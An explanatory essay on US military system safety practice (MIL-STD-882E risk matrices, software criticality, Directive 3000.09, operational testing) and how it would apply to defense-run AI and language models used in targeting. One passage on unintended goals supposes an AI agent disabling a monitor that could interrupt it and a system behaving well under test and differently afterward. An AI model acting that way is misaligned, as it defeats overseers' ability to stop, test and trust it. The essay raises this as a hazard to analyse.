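# Military safety engineering and weapons testing as a model for state-run AI

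## What is the military safety discipline, and what would a defense-run AI effort be?

System safety is the engineering practice of finding hazards in a machine during its design and removing or reducing them before an accident happens. The American armed forces developed it for ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s and have since applied it to aircraft, ships, munitions and software. The military safety discipline also includes two later additions, a special review for certain weapons that can select and attack targets on their own and an independent office that oversees the testing of new weapons. The discipline is now relevant to artificial intelligence because the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since late 2025) has opened general-purpose AI models to its whole workforce, and because some people want the state to own part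 or all of the companies that make such models.

### From crashes to contracts

Early aircraft designers learned about danger largely by building an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, flying it until a problem appeared or it crashed, then fixing the problem and flying again. According to O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety*, this "fly-fix-fly" approach worked best with low, slow aircraft. A crash destroyed a plane and perhaps killed its crew. A failure in a nuclear weapon or spacecraft could do far more damage, so engineers had to make those machines safe the first time.

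Early missile accidents forced the military to change its approach to safety. Nancy Leveson (2013) writes in *An Introduction to System Safety* that the first American intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan, were developed in the 1950s with no one specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and many problems in how the parts worked together went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within eighteen months of the fleet entering service. The Air Force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, but it could not do so with missiles, which had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management.

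The Air Force's Minuteman missile then became the first weapon with a formal system safety program written into its contract, so a builder who skipped the safety analysis would be in breach. Engineers on such programs developed the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works backward to the combinations of events that could produce it. Gordon's *Engineering Safety Into Missile-Space Systems* presented "System Safety Engineering" as a new methodology, required by contract, for complex missiles and spacecraft. In 1969 the Pentagon issued the first edition of MIL-STD-882, a system safety standard for all the services.

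Later editions kept the emphasis on starting early. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) described the main contribution of system safety as identifying hazards early, then eliminating or controlling them. Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety while they are still settling the concept, requirements and overall architecture. They can often design out a hazard they find at that stage. If they find it later, they usually have to add protective equipment, which costs more and works less well.

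Leveson points out that nuclear power and commercial aviation changed their designs slowly and let experience accumulate, while defense and space programs kept introducing unproven technology with few chances to test it. AI is also developing faster than experience with it accumulates, which is probably the best reason to think the military discipline might suit it. The discipline has moved to a new field before. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA modeled much of its safety program on the military ones. Leveson is less encouraging about the techniques themselves, which engineers devised for mainly electro-mechanical machines. In her judgment, attempts to apply them to systems full of software have had "only partial success".

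### The basic terms, with a tank as the example

The current edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event", as quoted in a briefing by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). The military calls this event a mishap, meaning an accident that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm.

Suppose a missile carries a pressurized propellant tank. Its specification is the written statement of what the tank must do and under what conditions, such as holding a given pressure for a given number of years across a given range of temperatures. Excess tank pressure in a silo where technicians work is a hazard, and a burst that injures one of them is a mishap. Engineers verify the tank by pumping it to the specified pressure and checking that it holds. They validate it by finding out whether it serves its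 users, for instance whether a crew can fuel and drain the missile in the time an alert allows. A tank can meet its specification in full and still be of little use to the crew if whoever wrote the specification misjudged the job.

A part can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a part will behave as specified, which can be established for the part alone. Safety depends on how the part interacts with everything around it, including people, so no one can judge whether a valve is safe without knowing where it is installed. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A tank with a higher burst pressure will fail less often, but may do more damage if it ruptures at that pressure. Leveson's example of a loss without any broken part is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its landing-leg sensors and software each worked as specified, but the spacecraft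 was lost because of how the sensors interacted with the logic that shut down the descent engines.

### Three institutions

MIL-STD-882 is the oldest of the three. It covers hardware and software from design through testing, production, use and disposal. Under it, a program's engineers identify hazards, rate them, reduce them and refer any remaining risk to an official whose acceptance is required. Pentagon program managers must run a system safety program based on the standard, according to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). The work involved depends a good deal on the contract. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety*, the catalogue entry for the September 2023 revision. The 2007 guide also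 calls for a "positive safety culture", which no contract can supply, and cites Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as cases where it was missing.

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. For certain autonomous weapons, top Pentagon officials must also approve the project in a senior review. The safety standard deals with how a machine might hurt someone by accident, while officials in a senior review decide more broadly whether the department should build or field a weapon with that degree of independence at all.

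Congress created the operational test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because the services were in effect grading weapons they wanted to buy. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, not to the managers whose programs are under test. The services still run the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programs, monitors the testing and gives its own judgment of the results.

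An armed drone that chose its own targets could meet all three on its way from contract to fielding, the point at which ordinary units receive it:

| Stage | Safety standard | Autonomy directive | Operational test office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and concept | The contract sets the safety tasks; engineers begin listing hazards | Senior review before formal development | Early look at the test strategy |
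| Design and developmental testing (does it meet its specification?) | Engineers remove or reduce hazards and check that the fixes work | Testing of the autonomous functions | Review of the plans for operational tests |
| Operational testing (does it work for ordinary troops in realistic conditions?) | Officials accept remaining risks before people are exposed to them | Evidence for the second review | Oversight of the tests and a report before full-rate production |
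| Fielding, use and disposal | Engineers track hazards and reassess them after changes | Senior review before fielding | Further tests of major upgrades |

The sequence assumes a program with a contract, a design that stabilizes, and a date when the system is ready. Missile and aircraft programs more or less have these, but a commercial AI model arrives already built, and its maker may replace it within months.

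### Buyer, partner, owner

A state can buy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) from companies, help companies build them, or own the project that builds them. A defense-run AI effort is a program in which a defense ministry owns, directs or closely controls the development of such models. A ministry that only buys models does not run such an effort, however large its orders.

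As of December 2026, the Pentagon buys AI on a very large scale. Its main channel is GenAI.mil, a platform where soldiers, civilian employees and contractors use commercial models. The Department of War's launch statement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), named Google's Gemini as the first of several. ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials' usage figures are hard to reconcile. In September, one official said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had ever used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than that total. By either figure, most of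 the workforce has tried it.

All three models on the platform are cleared for sensitive unclassified data at what the Pentagon calls Impact Level 5. That clearance concerns the security of the data storage. It doesn't cover how a model will behave, which is what a safety engineer or weapons tester would want to know.

The Pentagon also partners with AI companies. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit and described it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting, with information flowing in both directions, and those prototypes became the basis of tools that now run on classified networks. This is a closer relationship than a software sale,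 but it falls short of a defense-run effort because the joint work concerns military tools, while the companies still develop their general-purpose models for the commercial market. A presidential memo of June 2026 went further, calling for "deep, proactive" relationships between security agencies and AI companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

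Pentagon ownership of a frontier AI model is only a proposal. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argued against trying to outspend industry when he testified to Congress in May. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he noted that frontier AI companies had raised over $120 billion in 2025 and concluded that his department should "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation. The plan in the statement that comes closest to ownership is the AI Arsenal, a network of computing centers. Its largest sites, of 100 megawatts and more, would let the government train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. If the Pentagon used them to develop its own frontier model, it would become an owner in the full sense. But Stanley presented the Arsenal as a program to build computing centers, which is still some way from a working model.

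Public discussion of state ownership has mostly been about shares in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump spoke warmly in June of making the public a partner in these companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly floated a 5 percent stake for US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A stake of that size would bring in money without putting a defense ministry in charge. Outright nationalization, which Ackerman (2026) demanded in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, could put one in charge, depending on which part of the government took control.

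The Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after a September order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that existing programs continue under the new name. But the office's website now lists only two of its officials, and spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for command and targeting. This missing information is more troubling than the name change, because the military safety discipline requires a named person to sign for each remaining risk.

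### Malfunction, unintended goals and misuse

An AI system can do harm by malfunctioning, which here means getting its task wrong, as when a model misreads an image and reports a school as a barracks. Malfunctions include design errors and bad interactions between parts that each work correctly, as with the Mars lander. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide describes an unmanned weapon attacking a target that is no longer hostile, where a human might have noticed the change and held fire.

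A system may also pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. Developers train a modern AI model rather than write its behavior line by line, so it can pick up aims that earned good scores in training but differ from what the developers wanted. For example, an AI agent assigned to keep a network running might disable the monitor that could interrupt it. Such an agent may be very capable and working without a fault, but it is using its capability for the wrong goal. A capable system might also behave well during a test and differently afterward.

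Misuse is harm that the operator intends. A government could monitor its critics with a model that works perfectly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about this. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". When talks failed, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A hazard analysis could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the operator should be free to do. A ministry that owned its model would have no supplier to object to such uses.

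The military discipline developed mainly to deal with malfunctions. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), an earlier edition of MIL-STD-882, states in its foreword that its purpose is to protect people from "accidental death, injury, or occupational illness" and equipment from accidental damage. It also defines a hazard in terms of an unplanned event, which excludes misuse, because the operator has planned it. The definition does cover harm from an AI with unintended goals, since no human planned the harm, but the engineers who developed fault trees for missiles had no reason to consider a machine that might work against its own safeguards.

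If a defense ministry owned or directed the development of frontier models, would it bring a rigorous discipline for finding dangers early and testing independently, or habits that work only for hardware whose proper behavior someone can write down in advance?

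## How does MIL-STD-882 turn a hazard into a decision?

Under MIL-STD-882, engineers estimate how bad an accident could be and how likely it is. The resulting rating determines how senior an official must sign off before the program exposes anyone to the danger. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), sets out eight steps, and engineers may have to return to earlier ones as the design changes.

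### Planning and finding hazards (steps 1 and 2)

In the first step, the program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which safety requirements apply and who will accept risks. The program manager is the government official responsible for the weapon's cost, schedule and performance. The manager and contractor also set up a hazard tracking system, a running record of every hazard with its ratings, fixes, test evidence and signatures. Both can use it, and the government keeps rights to the data.

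Since a 2023 change to the standard, programs must also identify requirements for limiting harm to civilians at this step, according to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The Pentagon plan behind the change gives examples such as a weapon that its operators can abort after launch. This takes the standard slightly beyond accidents, since an attack that goes as planned can also kill civilians.

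In the second step, engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the ways people operate the machine and the environment where it will work. They draw on accident records and lessons from similar systems, which help less with a new kind of machine. The later steps depend on this search, because nobody rates or fixes a hazard that isn't on the list.

### Rating the risk (step 3)

Engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level. A hazard falls into a severity category if it could cause any one of the outcomes in that category's row below.

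| Severity | Death, injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | One or more lost work days | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
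| 4. Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The main text of the standard describes the probability levels in words. An appendix, which is guidance only, adds example numbers.

| Probability | Meaning for a single item | Example number |
|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 1 in 10 or more |
| B. Probable | Will occur several times in its life | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
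| C. Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D. Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in 1 million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E. Improbable | So unlikely that it may never occur | Under 1 in 1 million |
| F. Eliminated | Cannot occur, because the hazard is gone | None |

*Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a set of slides by an Air Force official and a Raytheon engineer (McAllister and Turner), describes the standard's probability thresholds as "done by committee (like a camel)". There were too few levels for each to be ten times rarer than the last, so the committee jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that came from munitions work and seemed unapproachable. The Remote level therefore covers a thousandfold range.

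The standard's verbal descriptions of probability also don't match its numbers well. It gives an event that will happen several times in an item's life a probability below 1 in 10, which is impossible if the probability covers that whole life. The numbers make more sense for a smaller unit of use. The appendix lets a program count by flight hour, missile firing, mile driven, year of service or the life of one item.

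Severity and probability together give a code, such as 1C for a Catastrophic hazard with an Occasional probability, and the matrix converts the code into a risk level:

| Severity | A. Frequent | B. Probable | C. Occasional | D. Remote | E. Improbable | F. Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| 2. Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
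| 3. Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 4. Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least Medium unless engineers eliminate it. Medium is a broad level that includes both a less than one-in-a-million chance of a death and a one-in-500 chance of an injury that makes someone miss a day of work. Software gets an additional rating based on how much control it has, because engineers can't estimate its failure rate from past data.

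### Choosing and checking fixes (steps 4 to 6)

The fourth step is to list possible fixes and estimate how much each would reduce the risk. The standard ranks fixes from most to least effective. For the pressurized propellant tank in a missile silo, the order might run as follows:

1. Design the hazard out, for instance by switching to a solid propellant that needs no such tank.
2. Alter the design to make an accident rarer or milder, perhaps by lowering the pressure.
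3. Add a safety device, such as a relief valve.
4. Add a warning, such as a pressure alarm.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The lower fixes depend more on people doing the right thing at the right moment. An alarm helps only if a technician hears it and has time to leave. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone. Training and protective equipment also cannot move a hazard to Eliminated.

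A program can still move down the list when a better fix is not feasible, and it weighs risk reduction against cost, schedule and performance. The standard also gives little guidance on how strong a fix each risk level calls for. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes this and proposes borrowing from a car industry standard.

In the fifth step, the program selects and implements fixes and presents the status of each hazard at technical reviews. In the sixth, engineers use analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection to verify that each fix is in place and validate that it works.

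### Signing for what remains (steps 7 and 8)

Risk acceptance is a named official's signed decision to live with the risk that remains. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the Pentagon's instruction on engineering, assigns the signatures by risk level:

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, its top weapons buyer, or the Pentagon-wide equivalent | Yes |
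| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
| Medium | The program manager | No |
| Low | The program manager | No |

The instruction was still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, in September 2026. The middle tier may be changing, though. The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, gives new portfolio acquisition executives the power to direct programs, move money and adjust features. They would probably be responsible for accepting Serious risks, and their job is to deliver "on time and under budget".

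Requiring a named official to sign for a risk makes someone with the authority to reduce it accountable, and that person cannot later claim not to have known about it. The worst risks must be accepted by someone above the manager who has to meet the deadline. The users' representative, an official of matching rank, speaks for the people who will face the danger. But everyone who signs belongs to the organization that buys the weapon. A manager under pressure also has a reason to rate a fatal hazard Improbable rather than Remote, because that lets the manager sign alone, without the superior's signature and the users' agreement that a Remote rating requires.

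An official's acceptance of a risk covers one configuration of the system, used in one way and in one environment. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing on the acceptance rules, says a program needs a new signature if the risk rises. This rule still applies in the eighth step, when the program tracks hazards for as long as the system is in use. If an accident shows that engineers rated a hazard too low, an official must accept the higher risk or stop using the equipment until engineers fix it. Gill writes that grounding the fleet is generally unacceptable to the forces using it. She recommends setting a deadline for the permanent fix and using signs, procedures and training in the meantime. That works only if someone enforces the deadline, and the V-22 Osprey aircraft flew for years with serious risks unresolved.

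Local rules can also change who signs to accept a risk. The U.S. Air Force's May 2026 rules for its Arnold test complex relabel the standard's Serious risks as Medium. The complex's commander can accept a High risk without consulting anyone outside, although two higher safety offices must be told within five working days. The rules also add a useful requirement that the commander review such risks every year.

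### A battery fire, worked through

Suppose a navy is buying an uncrewed patrol boat with a lithium-ion battery. Technicians work aboard while it charges in port. One overheated cell could ignite the rest and kill a technician, so the hazard is Catastrophic.

Engineers estimate one fire in every 100,000 charges. Each boat will charge 500 times in its life with technicians aboard, so the chance of a fire over that life is about 500 ÷ 100,000, or 5 in 1,000. That probability is Occasional, which makes the hazard a 1C, a High risk. The navy's acquisition executive would have to sign to accept the risk.

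A diesel engine would eliminate the battery hazard, but the boat has to run quietly. The engineers therefore choose a safer type of cell, which cuts the fire rate tenfold, and a charger that shuts off when a cell gets hot, which cuts it tenfold again. Finally, they add an interlock that stops charging whenever someone is aboard. It fails one time in 100, so it reduces the danger to technicians by a further factor of 100.

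| Design | Chance per boat lifetime | Risk level | Chance per charge | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 in 1,000 | High | 1 in 100,000 | Serious |
| Safer cells | 5 in 10,000 | Serious | 1 in 1 million | Serious |
| Automatic shut-off added | 5 in 100,000 | Serious | 1 in 10 million | Medium |
| Interlock added | 5 in 10 million | Medium | 1 in 1 billion | Medium |

Measured over the boat's lifetime, the final risk to technicians is 1E, or Medium, so the program manager can accept it. The interlock does not reduce the risk to the boat, which costs $4 million. Losing the boat in a fire would be a Critical mishap with a chance of 5 in 100,000. That risk is coded 2D, also Medium, so the program manager can accept it too. If the navy later installs a larger battery, it must assess the risk again.

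If the navy wanted to begin harbor trials before the interlock was ready, an official at the program executive officer level would have to accept a Serious risk for the trials, and the command whose technicians would be aboard would have to concur. The standard distinguishes this "event risk" from the initial risk and from the target the manager hopes to reach. Earlier editions used the term "residual risk" for the risk left after all the fixes. Gill explains that 882E dropped the term because officials must now accept a risk before any exposure to it, which may be well before the fixes are complete.

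The choice of unit makes a large difference. A team that counted by charge would start at Serious instead of High, and would reach Medium before anyone had installed the interlock. The standard doesn't specify which unit is right, but it requires programs to record their numerical definitions, so a careful reviewer could notice the choice.

The calculation also assumes that the shut-off and the interlock fail independently. If salt water corrodes their wiring and disables both, the danger to technicians returns to 5 in 10,000, a thousand times the final figure.

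### What the matrix leaves out

The top severity category, Catastrophic, has no upper limit. It covers one death, the loss of a $10 million aircraft and the destruction of a city. Improbable, the lowest probability level short of Eliminated, has no lower limit, and all three would be Medium risks if engineers judged them Improbable. A program can get approval for a modified matrix, and could perhaps add a higher severity category.

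The matrix can put risks in the wrong order. A $100,000 loss with a 1 in 50 chance of happening costs $2,000 on average, and the matrix rates it Serious. A $10 billion loss with a 1 in 2 million chance costs $5,000 on average but is rated only Medium. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who has written much of the modern work on system safety, cites a mathematical analysis that found matrices can be "worse than useless" when the severe events are the rare ones, as is usual with accidents.

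Probabilities are the weakest part of the rating. Leveson's 2019 paper *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* argues that nobody can accurately predict likelihood for a new system, because new technology and new uses make old data a poor guide. People also tend to judge an event unlikely when they can't easily imagine how it would happen. She knew of no scientific evaluation of whether risk matrices predict anything.

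Rating hazards one at a time can also understate risk. A helicopter crew might cope with losing its altitude reading, its heading or its internal radio, but crash if all three failed in fog. Splitting one hazard into several can lower its rating too. A fatal fire with a chance of 4 in a million is Serious, but if engineers list it as five separate fires with equally likely causes, each is Improbable and therefore Medium. The matrix has no way to add the risks back together. The appendix on software includes advice to analyze combinations of hardware, software and human errors, but engineers don't have to follow it.

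Leveson's best evidence comes from the Black Hawk helicopter. Its official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as Catastrophic but Improbable. Under the matrix that is a Medium risk, which a program manager can accept alone. The assessors counted on duplicate hardware and careful software development to prevent the loss. Leveson objects that duplicates protect against parts wearing out but not against a bad design, because both copies have the same flaw. Careful programming does not help either if the requirements are wrong. Her group found realistic ways that all the failures the assessment had dismissed as improbable could happen.

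The assessment also rated the likelihood of losing external communications as low. In 1994, American F-15s shot down two Black Hawks after communication broke down between the helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar plane. Leveson reports that the official matrix did not include this set of conditions.

Her other case is a naval vessel with a computerized positioning system. The vessel entered service based on its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like" a scenario her group had identified and the program had ignored. That is suggestive, but she calls her evidence anecdotal, and her own group collected it while promoting a rival method. The evidence shows that official assessments missed real dangers, but not how often they do so or how many false alarms her method raises.

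### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's alternative is based on her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Most accident models instead describe a chain of events, which Leveson (2004) acknowledged works well when a physical part breaks. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes an accident as the result of interactions that break a safety constraint, such as a limit on the pressure in a reactor. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, acts on a picture of the system's current state and updates that picture from feedback. If the picture is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even when every part is working.

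STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this model. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They map who or what controls each part of the system, including people and managers, and look for control actions that would be unsafe. Then they ask what could cause each unsafe action and write requirements to prevent it.

On the patrol boat, one unsafe action would be for the charger to keep charging an overheating cell. A broken sensor could cause that, but so could a working sensor at the cool end of the battery. It might also happen because technicians wedged the interlock open to keep it from stopping the charging every time they come aboard for a tool. No part has failed in the last two cases, so a list of component failures would miss both. Analysts can also do this analysis before a detailed design exists, while designing a hazard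 out is still cheap.

Leveson would accept a revised matrix in which engineers rate whole hazards instead of component failures, and judge how strong the available controls are instead of guessing at likelihood. Her example scale has four grades, from strongest to weakest: designers can eliminate the cause, they can reduce or control it through design, they can only detect it and limit the harm, or they have only training and procedures. This scale is close to the standard's own order of preference for fixes, which is one of the sounder parts of 882E, while the matrix is one of its weakest.

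Leveson tried a version of this for NASA on crewed space missions that had no history to draw on. Experts judged how well, and at what cost, designers could counter each hazard, and software combined the scores to rank hundreds of possible mission designs. She admits that such scales rest on the assumption that stronger controls make accidents rarer, and that no structured search can guarantee a complete list of causes. In 2026 she wrote that scientific comparisons with the traditional tools were only beginning.

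Parts of the armed forces are interested in improving the risk matrix. The Army funded Yoo and Gregorian's *Leveraging STPA to Create an Improved Risk Matrix* (2021), and one of the pair was a Navy flight instructor. The officials and engineers who maintain the standard have responded mainly by keeping the matrix. According to Hales, a Pentagon working group considered 31 outside standards as possible replacements for 882E and required any replacement to have a compatible matrix and formal risk acceptance. Only one candidate looked viable, and the group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard.

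That choice is defensible because officials need a common scale to decide who must sign, and a rough ranking may be good enough for that even if it predicts accidents poorly. The Black Hawk assessment weakens this defense, however, because a bad guess about probability can also send a fatal hazard to the wrong official. A scale based on the strength of controls could serve the same purpose, but someone would have to decide whose signature each grade requires.

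DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group's technical team had identified 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. If the group recommended a revision and the Pentagon's standards council approved it, the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, in stages. The Air Force's test-center rules of May 2026 still use 882E with the 2023 change.

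## What does the standard do with software, and with a learned model?

The risk matrix requires a probability, and engineers have no sound way to estimate one for software. They can test a thousand relief valves, count how many stick and expect roughly the same from the next thousand, because valves corrode and springs weaken at fairly steady rates. Code does not wear out, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, which do harm only when particular conditions trigger them. Engineers cannot tell how often those conditions will arise for a mistake they have not found. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also rules out historical data as a basis, because most software is specific to one application.

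Under the standard, engineers therefore first assess how much control the software has, instead of estimating probability. They combine this assessment with the severity of the possible accident to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs. The results then go back into the ordinary risk assessment.

### From control to rigor

Engineers begin with a functional hazard analysis, in which they list everything the system does and ask what would happen if each function failed. They then give each software function that affects safety a software control category:

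| Category | What the software does | What stands between an error and an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware | Nothing that can reliably step in |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Independent safety mechanisms, or the operator, with enough time to step in |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
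| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator | The operator need not act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | Not applicable |

The category and the severity together give a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
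|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a level of rigor, which is the minimum set of analysis and test tasks for software with that index. The analysis may cover the requirements (what the software must and must not do), the architecture (its main parts and their connections), the design (how each part works) and the code itself.

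| Index | Analysis | Safety testing | Risk recorded if the tasks are not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | In depth | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | In depth | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements, architecture | In depth | Medium |
| 4 | None | Yes | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

An index of 1 means that the software needs the most work, not that it is unacceptable. If a program leaves tasks undone, its engineers record the risk in the last column. The program manager must then either pay for the work or ask the official responsible for that risk level to accept it. A program can field software that nobody has fully analyzed, as long as a sufficiently senior official accepts the risk. This is a sensible default because it treats ignorance about software as itself a risk.

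An appendix suggests how to rate the defects engineers find. A defect is a High risk if it can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical accident. It is Serious if only one independent interlock or human action would still prevent the accident, Medium if two would, and Low if three would. This optional advice resembles Leveson's proposal to rate the strength of controls.

### One language model, three jobs

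Suppose an army headquarters installs a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and gives it more to do over time. The standard's definition of software includes commercial products, so the army has to rate the model even if a company built it. The worst possible accident is an artillery strike on the army's own troops, so the severity is Catastrophic at every stage.

At first the model summarizes patrol reports for staff officers. A summary that omitted a platoon's move into a village could contribute to a strike on that platoon, so the model can affect safety. But the officers also have a live map of friendly units, and nobody has to react to a summary to prevent an accident, so the software is Influential and its index is 3. A model that only summarized supply invoices would probably have no safety impact and need no safety work.

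The headquarters then asks the model to recommend targets, and an officer must approve each one before the guns fire. This would fall under category 3, which gives an index of 2, only if each hazardous condition had redundant, independent safeguards. On a strict reading, one officer's approval is not enough. The headquarters might add a separate program that blocks any strike within a kilometer of a friendly unit. The officer must also check each recommendation against something other than the model's own output, such as drone video, and needs enough time to do so.

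Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and the model makes 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. The officer has time to check 48 of them, so an officer who approves all 240 approves 192 without a proper check. For those 192, the blocking program is the only real safeguard, so the software belongs in category 2 and its index rises to 1, the same as for a model that fires without approval. If the blocking program takes its unit positions from the model's summaries, it isn't independent either, and the software belongs in category 1. Operators also tend to stop checking a system that is usually right, so the rating can become wrong even if the software doesn't change.

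Finally, the headquarters lets the model order strikes without approval. The model is now Autonomous, with an index of 1. If a supervisor had time to abort a strike and an independent means of doing so, the model could move to category 2, but the index for a Catastrophic accident would still be 1.

| The model's job | Control category | Index | Analysis required | Risk if the tasks are not done |
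|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes reports | 4 | 3 | Requirements, architecture | Medium |
| Recommends targets, with real independent checks | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Serious |
| Recommends targets, and the officer approves without checking | 2 or 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| Orders strikes without approval | 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |

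The same model could appear in every row, because the rating depends on the job. This works well for a missile's guidance program, which has one job until someone orders a modification, but a chatbot's job can change whenever a user types a different question. If an officer asks the summarizing model which of three buildings is the enemy command post, its answer is a target recommendation, and no engineer has rated the model for that job.

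Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a Navy paper published by the Naval Postgraduate School, found no gap in this part of the process. A function gets the same severity, control category and index whether or not it uses AI. But their test case was an invented system with a fixed set of functions, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. A program could restore a fixed set by restricting what users may ask or where the answers can go, but the model would lose some of the flexibility that makes it attractive.

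### What the tasks yield for a neural network

The rigor tasks assume that people wrote the software. A neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, is a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training program, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs score well on examples. The code that runs the finished network is fairly short, and the same code could run a good model or a dangerous one.

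Requirements analysis still works for the software around the model. Engineers can require that no firing order leave the system without an officer's code, then check that this requirement is complete and consistent with the others. They have more trouble writing requirements for the model's judgment. "Recommend only enemy positions" is a requirement, but it doesn't specify how to recognize an enemy position from three contradictory reports. If engineers could write down the rules for that, they could put them in ordinary code. Nagy and Sivapragasam advise programs to use ordinary code wherever it can meet the need.

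Architecture analysis probably keeps the most value. It can show which databases the model reads, which tools it can operate and whether the block on friendly fire is outside the model, where the model cannot change it. Engineers can also diagram the network's layers, but the diagram would reveal almost nothing about which targets the model will recommend.

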